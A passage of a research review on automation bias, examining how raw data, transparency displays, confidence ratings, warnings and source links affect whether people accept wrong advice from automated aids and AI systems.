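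Inattention may not fully explain every error in this group. Three of the four students remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the actual flow was much lower. The aid's diagnosis may have shaped what they saw, or what they remembered seeing a minute later. Inattention still played a part, since 73 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall their readings. But a student who sees a normal number because they expect one needs different help from a student who isn't concentrating. Marking the flow as abnormal might help both, but making it easier to open would not help either of them.

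The share of errors caused by incomplete checking seems to depend on how much people check. Bahner's students opened only about 60% of the relevant readings, so they had many chances to miss evidence that the advice was wrong. When nearly everyone opens nearly everything, as in the 2012 experiments, more of the remaining errors have to arise after people open the readings. A panel that showed all the readings at once might have prevented many of the errors in Bahner's study but far fewer in the 2012 experiments.

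### A drug reference one click away

Written information takes more interpretation than a flow reading, which either fits a diagnosis or doesn't. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in Australia to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case listed three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for the patient. The alert software flagged the unsafe medicine in some cases and was switched off in others. In the rest, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. Students made an error of commission if they left out a medicine the patient needed because of the false alert.

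The students could open a standard drug reference directly from the alert. The researchers told them to check alerts against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. The students still left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false alert, whereas they left out the comparable medicine in 7% of cases with the software off.

In this experiment the wrong advice was not to prescribe a drug, so the preference for action that Skitka described can't explain why students followed it. The software may have contributed, because students could accept an alert by removing the drug but had to give a reason for overriding it. Leaving out a drug may also have felt safer than prescribing one the computer had just warned against.

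Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, checked the system's logs to see who had opened the reference. Students had looked up the relevant medicine for 111 of 227 false alerts. They followed 46% of the false alerts for which they had looked up the medicine and 83% of the others.

The students chose when to open the reference, so the gap between 83% and 46% may be larger or smaller than the effect of reading it. Students who already doubted an alert had more reason to look, which would make the gap larger. Some may also have known that the medicine was safe and overridden the alert without looking, which would make the gap smaller. If the whole gap were due to reading the page, getting every student to read it would cut the commission error rate from 65% to 46%, and students would still follow nearly half of the false alerts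 with the contrary evidence open in front of them.

Some of those remaining errors were probably due more to the material than to the advice. When the software was off, students who opened the page on the unsafe medicine still missed the problem 35% of the time. Rejecting a false alert may be harder still, since the student must be satisfied that the page gives no reason to withhold the drug. Time spent checking also mattered, as it did in the life-support plant. With the faulty software, students who followed the false alert spent about 24% of their task time reading the reference, compared with 30% for those who did not follow it.

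The alerts also changed which reference pages students opened. When the software was off, they opened the page on the unsafe medicine 47% of the time. With the faulty software, which gave no alert for that medicine, they opened its page only 15% of the time, but they opened the page on the wrongly flagged medicine about half the time. The reference was equally accessible in both conditions.

The students had no deadline and no second task. Neither interruptions nor a longer list of medicines clearly changed how often they followed false alerts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to tasks competing for attention. The prescribing results suggest that people also limit their checking when they have plenty of time.

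### Training, orders and warnings

When people have the evidence but don't use it well, an obvious remedy is to tell them to check it. Skitka tried this in her second flight study, with 48 students working alone and 96 in two-person crews. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they had to. She gave a third group the same order and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

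On average, the group that could check followed 3.84 of the 6 wrong instructions, the group that had to check followed 3.31, and the group that learned about the errors followed 2.59. Learning about the errors thus cut errors of commission by about a third compared with normal training, but it had no effect on errors of omission. Skitka found that the order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member had no reliable effect.

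The lack of a reliable effect does not show that the order to verify had no effect. With about 32 crews in each training group, the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a slight increase in errors under that order to a fall of nearly one and a half errors. The co-pilots were also not free to watch the gauges, because Skitka gave them 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot with no other task might have caught more errors.

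The students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so their training reduced the problem but was far from preventing it. The improvement is therefore compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Seeing the aid fail may teach people more. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of those 44 students, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, the students who saw the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings in between (97.4% against 92.0%). Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses but their checking did not decline, so a trust questionnaire alone would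 not have detected the lasting part of the effect.

People can learn a narrow lesson from seeing an aid fail, though. Bahner and colleagues let half their students see the aid fail to report two faults during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, only 18% of these students overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. Yet they followed the wrong diagnosis at the end just as often as the others did. They had learned to watch the plant when the aid reported nothing, which didn't help them reject a wrong diagnosis. To reduce errors of commission, training probably has to include wrong advice, and showing people that the machine is fallible in general may not be enough.

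Researchers have recently returned to a simpler measure, the written warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. An AI helped with the first 60 images and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants had the raw data, since they could see the cells for themselves. They then classified 25 more images without the AI, so the researchers could test whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

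In the first experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the instructions emphasised that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they emphasised, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistake. The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI. They made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning, so on this task the warning only partly undid the harm that the biased AI caused.

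Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of message on people choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those reminded of their own responsibility for the decision did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this correlation doesn't establish that the message led to better choices. The group told about system errors rated their own decisions more highly, but self-ratings are a poor guide to whether people accepted wrong advice less often.

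These studies suggest that telling people how the aid fails works better than telling them to be careful. This makes sense if people check when they think it worthwhile, because information about failures can raise their estimate of how often the advice is wrong, while an order to verify does not. Nearly everyone in the flight, life-support and prescribing experiments, however, had already heard that the aid could be wrong, and these routine notices did not prevent most of the errors.

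### How much the raw data helped

None of these experiments compared people who had the raw data with people who didn't. They show that access isn't enough to prevent errors of commission, but it may still prevent some, and these experiments can't directly measure how many.

Access to the raw data helped students considerably in both Manzey and colleagues' first experiment and Skitka's, though much less than it could have. The effect in Manzey's experiment can be roughly estimated. The aid had been right about 18 faults in a row before it failed, so a student without the readings would have had almost no reason to reject the next diagnosis, and the commission error rate would presumably have been close to 100%. With the readings available, it was 43%. Among students who had the readings and no aid, 7% got the diagnosis wrong. If these assumptions hold, access to the readings closed about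 three fifths of the gap in error rates between students with only the advice and students with only the readings. By the same reasoning, Skitka's students would have followed nearly all six wrong instructions without their gauges and map, and having them prevented about two of those errors.

These experiments tested raw data under favourable conditions. The gauges in the flight studies were always right, and the students knew it. Training on the life-support plant covered every possible fault, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A pharmacist had helped confirm that the drug reference contained what the students needed. In practice, operators often have to consider whether a gauge is broken or relies on the same faulty sensor as the advice. With evidence they can't fully trust, they would probably correct fewer errors than these figures suggest.

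Staging a single failure for each person also limits what an experiment can detect, because each participant contributes only one yes or no. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, which had 14 students in each group, error rates of 36% and 50% represent five and seven students. Five errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%, and seven with a rate from 23% to 77%. The similar numbers of errors with the three aids are therefore weak evidence that the type of aid makes no difference. Error rates also varied between similar experiments. With the same kind of aid and no earlier failure, 5 of 14 students (36%) followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment and 9 of 44 (20%) in the second, perhaps because the second group had an extra practice session.

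Researchers can make the aid fail repeatedly, as Skitka did, but then it becomes conspicuously unreliable, and people can learn from the early mistakes. An aid that is wrong once in 19 diagnoses is much less reliable than many that people use at work. It isn't obvious which way this difference skews the results, because experienced operators know their systems better than students and have more to lose from a mistake, but they may also have seen the aid be right for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to compress months or years of experience into a few hours. Their students made no more errors of commission after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but this is little guide to how carefully someone checks after 10,000.

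## Experiments that add the system's reasoning or the facts it used

Operators can use raw data to work out the answer themselves, but this takes effort. A transparent display can instead show how the automated aid reached its advice, so that operators can see mistakes in its reasoning. Such displays usually make people more accurate overall, but much of the gain can come from accepting correct advice more often. Their effect on errors of commission has ranged from a clear reduction to an apparent increase.

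### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The model has three levels. Level 1 shows what the automated system is trying to do, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the results it predicts if the operator follows its advice.

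In the fuel-valve example, a level 1 display would show that the aid recommends closing the valve to stop a leak. Level 2 would add that the measured flow is higher than the engine can burn, and level 3 would add that closing the valve will stop the fuel loss but also the engine. If the aid had used the wrong figure for the engine's maximum consumption, an operator who knew the right one could spot the mistake at level 2. None of the three levels would by itself reveal a failed flow sensor.

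### Choosing an uninhabited vehicle

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested a display that exposed an automated aid's faulty reasoning. In the experiment, at the University of Western Australia, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as an aircraft or a boat, to send to a search area. The better choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The screen gave the importance of each factor, and symbols on a map showed how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. The aid, called the Recommender, proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B, and after each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

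The aid was right in 75% of missions, and the students knew that it was only reasonably reliable. Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. Students had the map and the vehicles' figures in both conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the aid's reasoning to raw data they already had. The low-transparency display showed only the importance the aid assigned to each factor. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the aid favored on each factor, and its bar graphs showed which conditions the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

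Whenever the aid was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. With high transparency, students could see the error because a symbol on the map was missing from the graph or the graph showed the wrong number for it.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 14% | 9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 86.5% |
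| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

High transparency reduced wrongful rejections by about a third but barely changed the commission error rate. Almost all of the four-point gain in accuracy came from missions in which the aid was right. The experiment was large enough that, even on cautious assumptions about how much students varied, a true fall of more than about six percentage points in the commission error rate is unlikely. Running out of time counted as a mistake, so the true commission error rates may be slightly lower than those reported.

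The students could have made much better decisions with the information on the screen. In 10% of the missions with right advice, the graphs contained a mistake too small to change the answer. A student who rejected the advice whenever the graph disagreed with the map would have rejected those recommendations unnecessarily, but would have made no errors of commission and reached an accuracy of 92.5%. The students didn't come close to this, which suggests that they were not systematically comparing the graph with the map. They also decided about a second faster with high transparency, although there was more to read. Perhaps they used the graphs mainly as a summary of the reasons for the advice.

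Tatasciore and colleagues also report that transparency improved sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong. This sounds as if it should mean fewer errors of commission, but it need not. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *W* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts each share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

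sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*W*)

bias = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*W*)]

A more negative bias means that students are more ready to accept advice, right or wrong. The average acceptance rates imply that sensitivity rose from about 1.66 to 1.95 and that bias moved from −0.25 to −0.36. (Averaging each student's own scores gives somewhat higher sensitivities, 1.81 and 2.15.) If bias had stayed at −0.25, the higher sensitivity would have cut the commission error rate from 28% to about 23%, but students' greater willingness to accept advice cancelled almost all of that benefit.

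The students' practice missions, done without the aid, provide a rough baseline: they chose the wrong vehicle about 17% of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, they made the same kind of mistake 27% or 28% of the time, depending on the display. If the missions were equally difficult, the wrong advice raised the error rate by about ten percentage points. The low-transparency aid made students faster than they had been in practice but no more accurate. However, they had completed only 20 practice missions and might have improved further without help.

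Related experiments on uninhabited vehicles give mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gegoff and others that varied both the aid's reliability and its transparency. Higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, but it is discouraging because most aids in regular use are highly reliable. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others, greater transparency made people accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice.

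Prompting people to look more carefully doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the same kind of task, but participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, but the feedback neither improved accuracy nor made transparency more useful. Skitka had found much the same when she ordered students to verify a flight aid's instructions. The accuracy gain in the 2025 study could have come from fewer rejections of correct advice, as it did in 2024.

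Transparent displays usually combine a recommendation with extra information, so it is hard to tell which one affects people's decisions. Gegoff and colleagues separated the two in a 2025 experiment. The extra information improved accuracy only when people also received a recommendation, but recommendations made people worse at distinguishing accurate system information from inaccurate information. An aid that supplies both may therefore weaken the scrutiny people need to reject wrong advice using that information. Letting people examine the information before they see the recommendation might help.

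### Stating the aid's confidence

An aid's stated confidence could help operators decide when to examine its reasoning. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate. Of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block of 100 missions, 20 had the lower confidence rating, so a student who looked closely at the recommendations with that rating could have caught most of the aid's errors.

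The students used the confidence ratings. They accepted about 26% of the wrong recommendations that came with lower confidence, compared with 36% of those that came with higher confidence. They also rejected correct recommendations more often when confidence was lower. But they made about as many errors of commission overall as the group that saw no ratings. In a typical block, they accepted about five of the 20 wrong recommendations with lower confidence and two of the five with higher confidence, or 28% altogether.

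Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low confidence ratings to prompt students to consult the bar graphs, making high transparency most useful in those missions. They found no such interaction. When confidence was low, students took longer and reported a higher workload, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The rating seems to have changed how willing they were to agree with the advice in general.

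An earlier study of pilots and aircraft icing had a more favourable result. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots were less prone to automation bias when they saw the aid's current confidence rather than only its overall reliability. When that aid's confidence was low, it was right 25% of the time, so pilots could avoid many errors by always doing the opposite of its low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. This strategy would have failed in the vehicle experiment, where even low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time. Stated confidence may help most when it identifies advice that is more likely to be wrong than right, which a well-designed aid would seldom give.

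### Facts that could contradict the advice

Errors of commission fell most clearly when people were given facts about the situation but no explanation of the AI's reasoning. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked participants to command a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe. Everyone saw six charts describing the proposed landing, including its speed, heating and route. Participants made an initial decision, learned whether the AI recommended going ahead, and then made a final decision.

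Some participants also received facts that the AI used, which the researchers called the world state. These were the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. One group saw only the charts, a second could also read the facts, and a third had to answer a simple question about each fact, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. The researchers ran the study twice, with 90 people each time. The AI was always right in the first phase. In the second phase it was right 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions that participants had to discover.

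In the first phase, the facts mainly improved people's own judgement. Before seeing the recommendation, participants without the facts agreed with the perfect AI in roughly 60% to 85% of cases, while those with the facts agreed in 80% to 95%. After seeing it, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. The accurate AI made up for the missing information, so the facts made little difference to final decisions in this phase.

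In the second phase, when the AI was wrong, participants with more world-state information agreed with it less often, and the rate fell towards 40% among those who had answered questions about the facts. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0006). When the AI was right, agreement tended to rise with more information. These opposite changes partly cancelled out, so agreement across all cases did not differ clearly between the groups (*p* = 0.08).

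A commission error rate of around 40% is still high for people who had the relevant facts and had already recorded their own decision. Participants who received the facts also reported more effort and mental demand. Half the participants had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain, but this did not clearly reduce agreement with wrong advice. The new information seems to have been what helped, though the questions may have helped people absorb it. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, a journal article on the study, adds that participants could identify the situations in which the AI's advice was untrustworthy.

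Participants who received the world-state facts also judged whether conditions were risky and then saw the AI's own judgement, which was always correct. The control group did neither. Someone who had just learned from the AI that conditions were risky had reason to doubt its later advice to land, so the benefit may have come partly from seeing the AI's judgement. Another group that received the facts without that judgement would have shown whether it did.

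*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes similar research with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. It performed perfectly for several blocks, and then its advice sent one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers usually see traffic from above and have to work out height differences from other information, but half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side. The aid's first failure reduced their success at keeping aircraft apart much less than it reduced the other half's.

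The side view also improved participants' answers to questions about the current traffic, and it helped a little when the aid was right. It made conflicts between the recommendation and the traffic visible, much as the highlighted path did in the maze experiment. The result is good evidence that this sort of display can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 24 people, and each person could experience a first failure only once.

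The type of aid also affects how well people cope when automation fails. Wickens describes another experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some had a line on the screen showing the recommended route, while others had an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six successful runs, the line led into a table because the system had the wrong coordinates. People with the autopilot had done better on the earlier runs but coped worse with the failure. Those with only the line had gained some of the benefits of automation, with little harm when it failed. They still had to watch where they were steering the arm, which may have kept them paying attention to the raw data.

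Extra facts do not help people reject wrong advice if they contain the same error as the advice. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), students decided whether to close a school because of snow, and were to close it if they expected at least six inches. A forecasting service correctly predicted whether snowfall would reach six inches either 70% or 90% of the time. Each student made ten decisions from the forecast alone and ten when also given data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction. In the first experiment (202 students analyzed), Short chose the data to match the forecast even when the forecast was wrong.

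Students said they trusted individual forecasts more when they could see these data. They followed the forecasts about as often with the data as without them, but at the lower level of reliability their odds of making the right decision were about 29% lower with the data. People who follow advice equally often but are right less often are accepting more wrong advice and rejecting more right advice, so Short's figures imply a higher commission error rate with the added data.

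The data may not have caused all of this increase. Each display had its own fixed set of ten forecasts, and the two sets contained different errors. In the 70% condition, for example, two of the forecasts without data wrongly implied that the school could stay open and one that it should close. The forecasts with data included one error of the first kind and two of the second. Students may have found one set harder. Short's result nevertheless shows that people can trust advice more because of data that cannot reveal its errors.

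### Explanations, trust and responsibility

Extra information can also affect how people see the aid. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated this by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation of how much each feature of the car had influenced it. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data so that it would be wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

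The researchers counted how often participants replaced a right first answer with wrong advice (a negative consultation) and a wrong first answer with right advice (a positive consultation). Participants averaged 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good, as one might expect when half its advice was wrong.

Afterwards, participants rated the AI's transparency, its competence and its responsibility for the result. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three ways perceived transparency could affect negative consultations. The figures are standardised, so a value of 0.2 means that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency goes with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in negative consultations.

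| Route | Effect on negative consultations |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and each of these attitudes was associated with following more wrong advice. Together, these indirect effects outweighed the direct one, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues interpret this to mean that transparency gives people a better basis for criticizing the AI but also makes it seem competent enough not to need criticism.

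This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the table suggests. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the attitudes, and did so after the task. People who had repeatedly switched to the AI's answers might then have rated it as competent and responsible to justify switching. The ratings were also closely related, with a correlation of 0.774 between transparency and trust. The direct protective effect of transparency appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more negative consultations.

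The randomised comparison is more informative about the effect of explanations. The correlation between receiving them and making negative consultations was 0.105, or about 0.3 more negative consultations per person over the 12 cars. With 200 participants, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.14). Explanations also raised perceived transparency by only an estimated 0.19 on the standardised scale. The study gives no evidence that explanations protected people from wrong advice, and only weak evidence that they made matters worse.

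In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), 24 chemical engineering students used an AI's help to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve. The display presented the AI's reasoning as a graph of the most influential readings, a set of decision rules, or both. None of these clearly improved the students' performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the AI. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, but the result is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that explaining an AI's reasoning need not help people verify its answer.

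### Why the pooled analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses of transparency experiments reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled 81 studies and found large benefits from transparency. Rajabiyazdi identified 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and pooled ten of them in one of her analyses. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she says these ten do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average.

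Both analyses use effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups in standard deviations. As Short reports them, Sargent and colleagues' results separate routine work from recovery after the automation fails:

| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine work | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

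The reduction in errors after a failure is less than half the reduction in routine work. An effect of −0.44 would reduce an error rate of 50% to about 31% under a standard conversion, while an effect of −1.02 would reduce it to about 14%. The −0.44 figure is more relevant to errors of commission, although it also covers failures that involve no wrong advice, such as automation that stops working. The overall figure of −0.99 mostly reflects routine work.

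The figures for dependence are puzzling because they imply that transparency made people depend much more on automation that had failed, yet make fewer errors. The two figures may come from different studies, or some researchers may have counted sensible use of the parts that still worked as dependence. Either way, fewer errors after a failure do not necessarily mean that people became more willing to reject the aid's advice.

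Mixing right and wrong advice can't by itself explain why Rajabiyazdi's analysis found no clear improvement. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency reduced errors both in routine work and after failures, so any average of the two effects would fall between −0.44 and −1.02, which is still a benefit. Rajabiyazdi's analysis would have to differ from Sargent's in its studies, comparisons or outcomes.

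Its smaller size is not enough to explain this either. Suppose the true benefit averaged 0.99 across studies, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Ten experiments with 40 people each would then typically estimate that average with a margin of error of about 0.6, which is enough to distinguish it from zero. The ten studies would probably miss such a large benefit only if their effects varied even more, so it is more likely that they measured something different.

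The comparisons differ. Rajabiyazdi pooled randomised experiments that added exactly one type of information, such as the aid's current status or its reasoning, to a display that could already show several others. Sargent and colleagues included studies that introduced transparency or increased its level, and they counted explanations, confidence ratings and raw data as transparency. Adding several types of information at once to a bare recommendation will probably have a larger effect than adding one type to an already informative display. Rajabiyazdi's result is probably more relevant to a designer deciding whether to add a single panel to an existing system.

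Rajabiyazdi also notes that many experiments did not report their results in a form she could use, and that she had not yet assessed the experiments' quality or the risk of publication bias. If researchers are more likely to publish positive results, both pooled averages may be too favourable. Two thirds of the experiments that measured performance were not in this analysis, and including them could change her conclusion in either direction.

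Reviews that describe the evidence without pooling it tend to be cautiously positive about transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 studies. According to Short, it found better performance overall. Some studies showed no gain in accuracy, but none showed a significant loss. In a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara observes that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best results. Neither finding establishes how transparency affects errors of commission.

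The result of a single experiment can depend on which outcome is chosen. In the 2024 vehicle study, the effect of transparency on accepting right advice was 0.70 for students without confidence ratings and 0.57 for those with them. Its effect on sensitivity was 0.39 and 0.32, respectively, and its effect on rejecting wrong advice was close to zero. The same experiment could therefore enter a pooled analysis as evidence of a fairly large benefit, a small one or none. To find out whether transparency reduces errors of commission, researchers would have to pool only the results for wrong advice, which many experiments do not report separately.

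## Experiments that show where data came from and what the advice depends on

Showing an aid's reasoning often can't reveal that a reading is bad, but showing where the data came from and what the advice depends on might. Very few experiments have varied either kind of display directly. The closest is a study in which airline pilots had better or worse information and could see more or less of how an aid had processed it. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on AI-written answers with links to sources, and from psychology experiments in which several reports repeat one source. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators given a diagram of a system's dependencies follow wrong advice less often than operators without one.

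### What such a display would contain

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, because designers rarely used the published advice on human-machine teams. The guide turns research on these teams into requirements that engineers can adapt for a particular system. Several of the requirements are about where data came from. The table lists these alongside the false leak warning from the fuel-valve example.

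| What the display shows | In the false leak warning | Closest requirement in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One flow sensor near the tank | Let users view the sources and judge their reliability |
| Age | The last live reading came just after the engine started | Give details of when the information was last updated |
| Processing | The software repeats the last value when the signal drops out | Show intermediate results, and the assumptions behind calculations |
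| Missing inputs | The aid never used the float gauge in the tank | Inform users about information the aid did not consider |
| Shared components | The fuel-remaining figure relies on the same flow sensor | None |

The requirement on missing inputs may be the most practical. In the guide's example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and tells the pilot that it did not account for the wind. The pilot then knows what to check without studying how the assistant works.

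McDermott and colleagues describe their requirements as evidence-based and cite earlier research for most of them. They cite none for the requirement to show when information was last updated or for the one about assumptions. Both requirements are sensible, but their inclusion in the guide isn't evidence that anyone has measured their effect on errors.

None of the requirements includes a display of shared components. One calls for displays that reveal relationships among data, which could include dependencies. Another group, on avoiding failures with a common source, calls for several ways to recognise a problem and recover from it. That could make the whole system more robust, but it wouldn't show an operator that two matching figures come from the same sensor.

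Some of the guide's other advice could make dependencies harder to see. To save the operator mental effort, it recommends combining information from several sources and presenting results the system has already calculated. The fuel-remaining figure is one such result. A designer can serve both aims by showing the combined figure and letting the operator click on it to see its parts, but the provenance is then useful only if operators do so.

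### Airline pilots with missing information

Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues (2017), in *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*, studied software that collects, processes and presents information to pilots. According to Iowa State University's *Information Automation*, their aid helped pilots decide when and where to divert a flight, and let them consider how a diversion would affect the later schedules of aircraft, crews, maintenance and passengers. The researchers, who worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined the quality of the information, the complexity of the display, and "automation visibility", meaning how much of the aid's processing the pilots could see.

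Pilots had difficulty detecting poor information even at the highest level of visibility, so seeing how the aid worked was not enough to expose bad data. *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation* (Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the research, implies that pilots sometimes compensated for poor information. When they didn't, they tended to trust the aid too much. When information was missing and workload was high, they chose the plan at the top of the aid's list, although it was not the best one.

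That is an error of commission, though possibly a mild one, since a second-best diversion may still be acceptable. Missing information is also especially hard to notice, because it doesn't conflict with other numbers on the screen, as a wrong number may, and the list of plans still looks complete. A display can show in detail how an aid used its inputs without drawing attention to an input it never had. The cockpit assistant that reports that it ignored the wind addresses this problem more directly.

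The effect on trust is more worrying. Poor information lowered the pilots' trust in the aid, as it should have, but greater visibility offset this loss. If visibility restores trust without helping people find the fault, it makes them more likely to accept wrong advice. Alternatively, pilots who could see the processing may have rightly trusted it while doubting the data that went in. Trust ratings can't distinguish between these two interpretations, so a better test is how often pilots at each level of visibility chose the wrong plan when the information was poor.

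The role of workload is also uncertain because the pilots reported it themselves. Confusion about the problem might have led a pilot both to report a high workload and to accept the aid's first suggestion, even if the workload didn't cause the choice. Still, Dorneich and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers should weigh the benefit of extra information about the automation against the time and attention it takes to read. Newer cockpits make this trade-off harder. *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* compared the Boeing 737-500 with the 787 and the Airbus A320 with the A350, and confirmed that the more advanced aircraft present more information, most of it visual.

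### Do people open the sources?

Much of the evidence on provenance now comes from studies of chatbots, because many of them link their answers to web pages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, an invented AI that was wrong on half of them. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither, assigned at random. The explanations gave facts supporting the answer but did not describe how the AI had reached it. The researchers used ChatGPT to write explanations for both right and wrong answers, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find the web pages.

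| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if 90% of answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources cut the commission error rate from about 81% to 73%, averaged over answers with and without an explanation. Explanations raised it from about 73% to 80%, averaged over answers with and without sources. Both also made people accept more right answers, so only sources improved how people responded to both right and wrong answers.

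All these commission error rates are very high, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants would have guessed. When participants saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Much of the 78% is therefore not an effect of the advice. The differences between the rows are more informative, because the kinds of support were randomly assigned to questions.

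The last column of the table shows what would happen with a better AI if people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates. Sources alone still give the fewest errors of commission, but sources with an explanation give the highest accuracy. The combination gives higher accuracy than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. A designer who tests only for accuracy would add the explanation, which would raise the commission error rate by almost nine percentage points.

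Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Those 45 people accounted for more than half of the occasions when anyone opened a source. Overall, participants opened sources on 26% of the occasions when they could. In a preliminary study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the figure was 64%. People probably check more when they have to explain themselves to a researcher, so observing them can overstate how much they check alone.

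| When the answer was wrong | Commission error rate |
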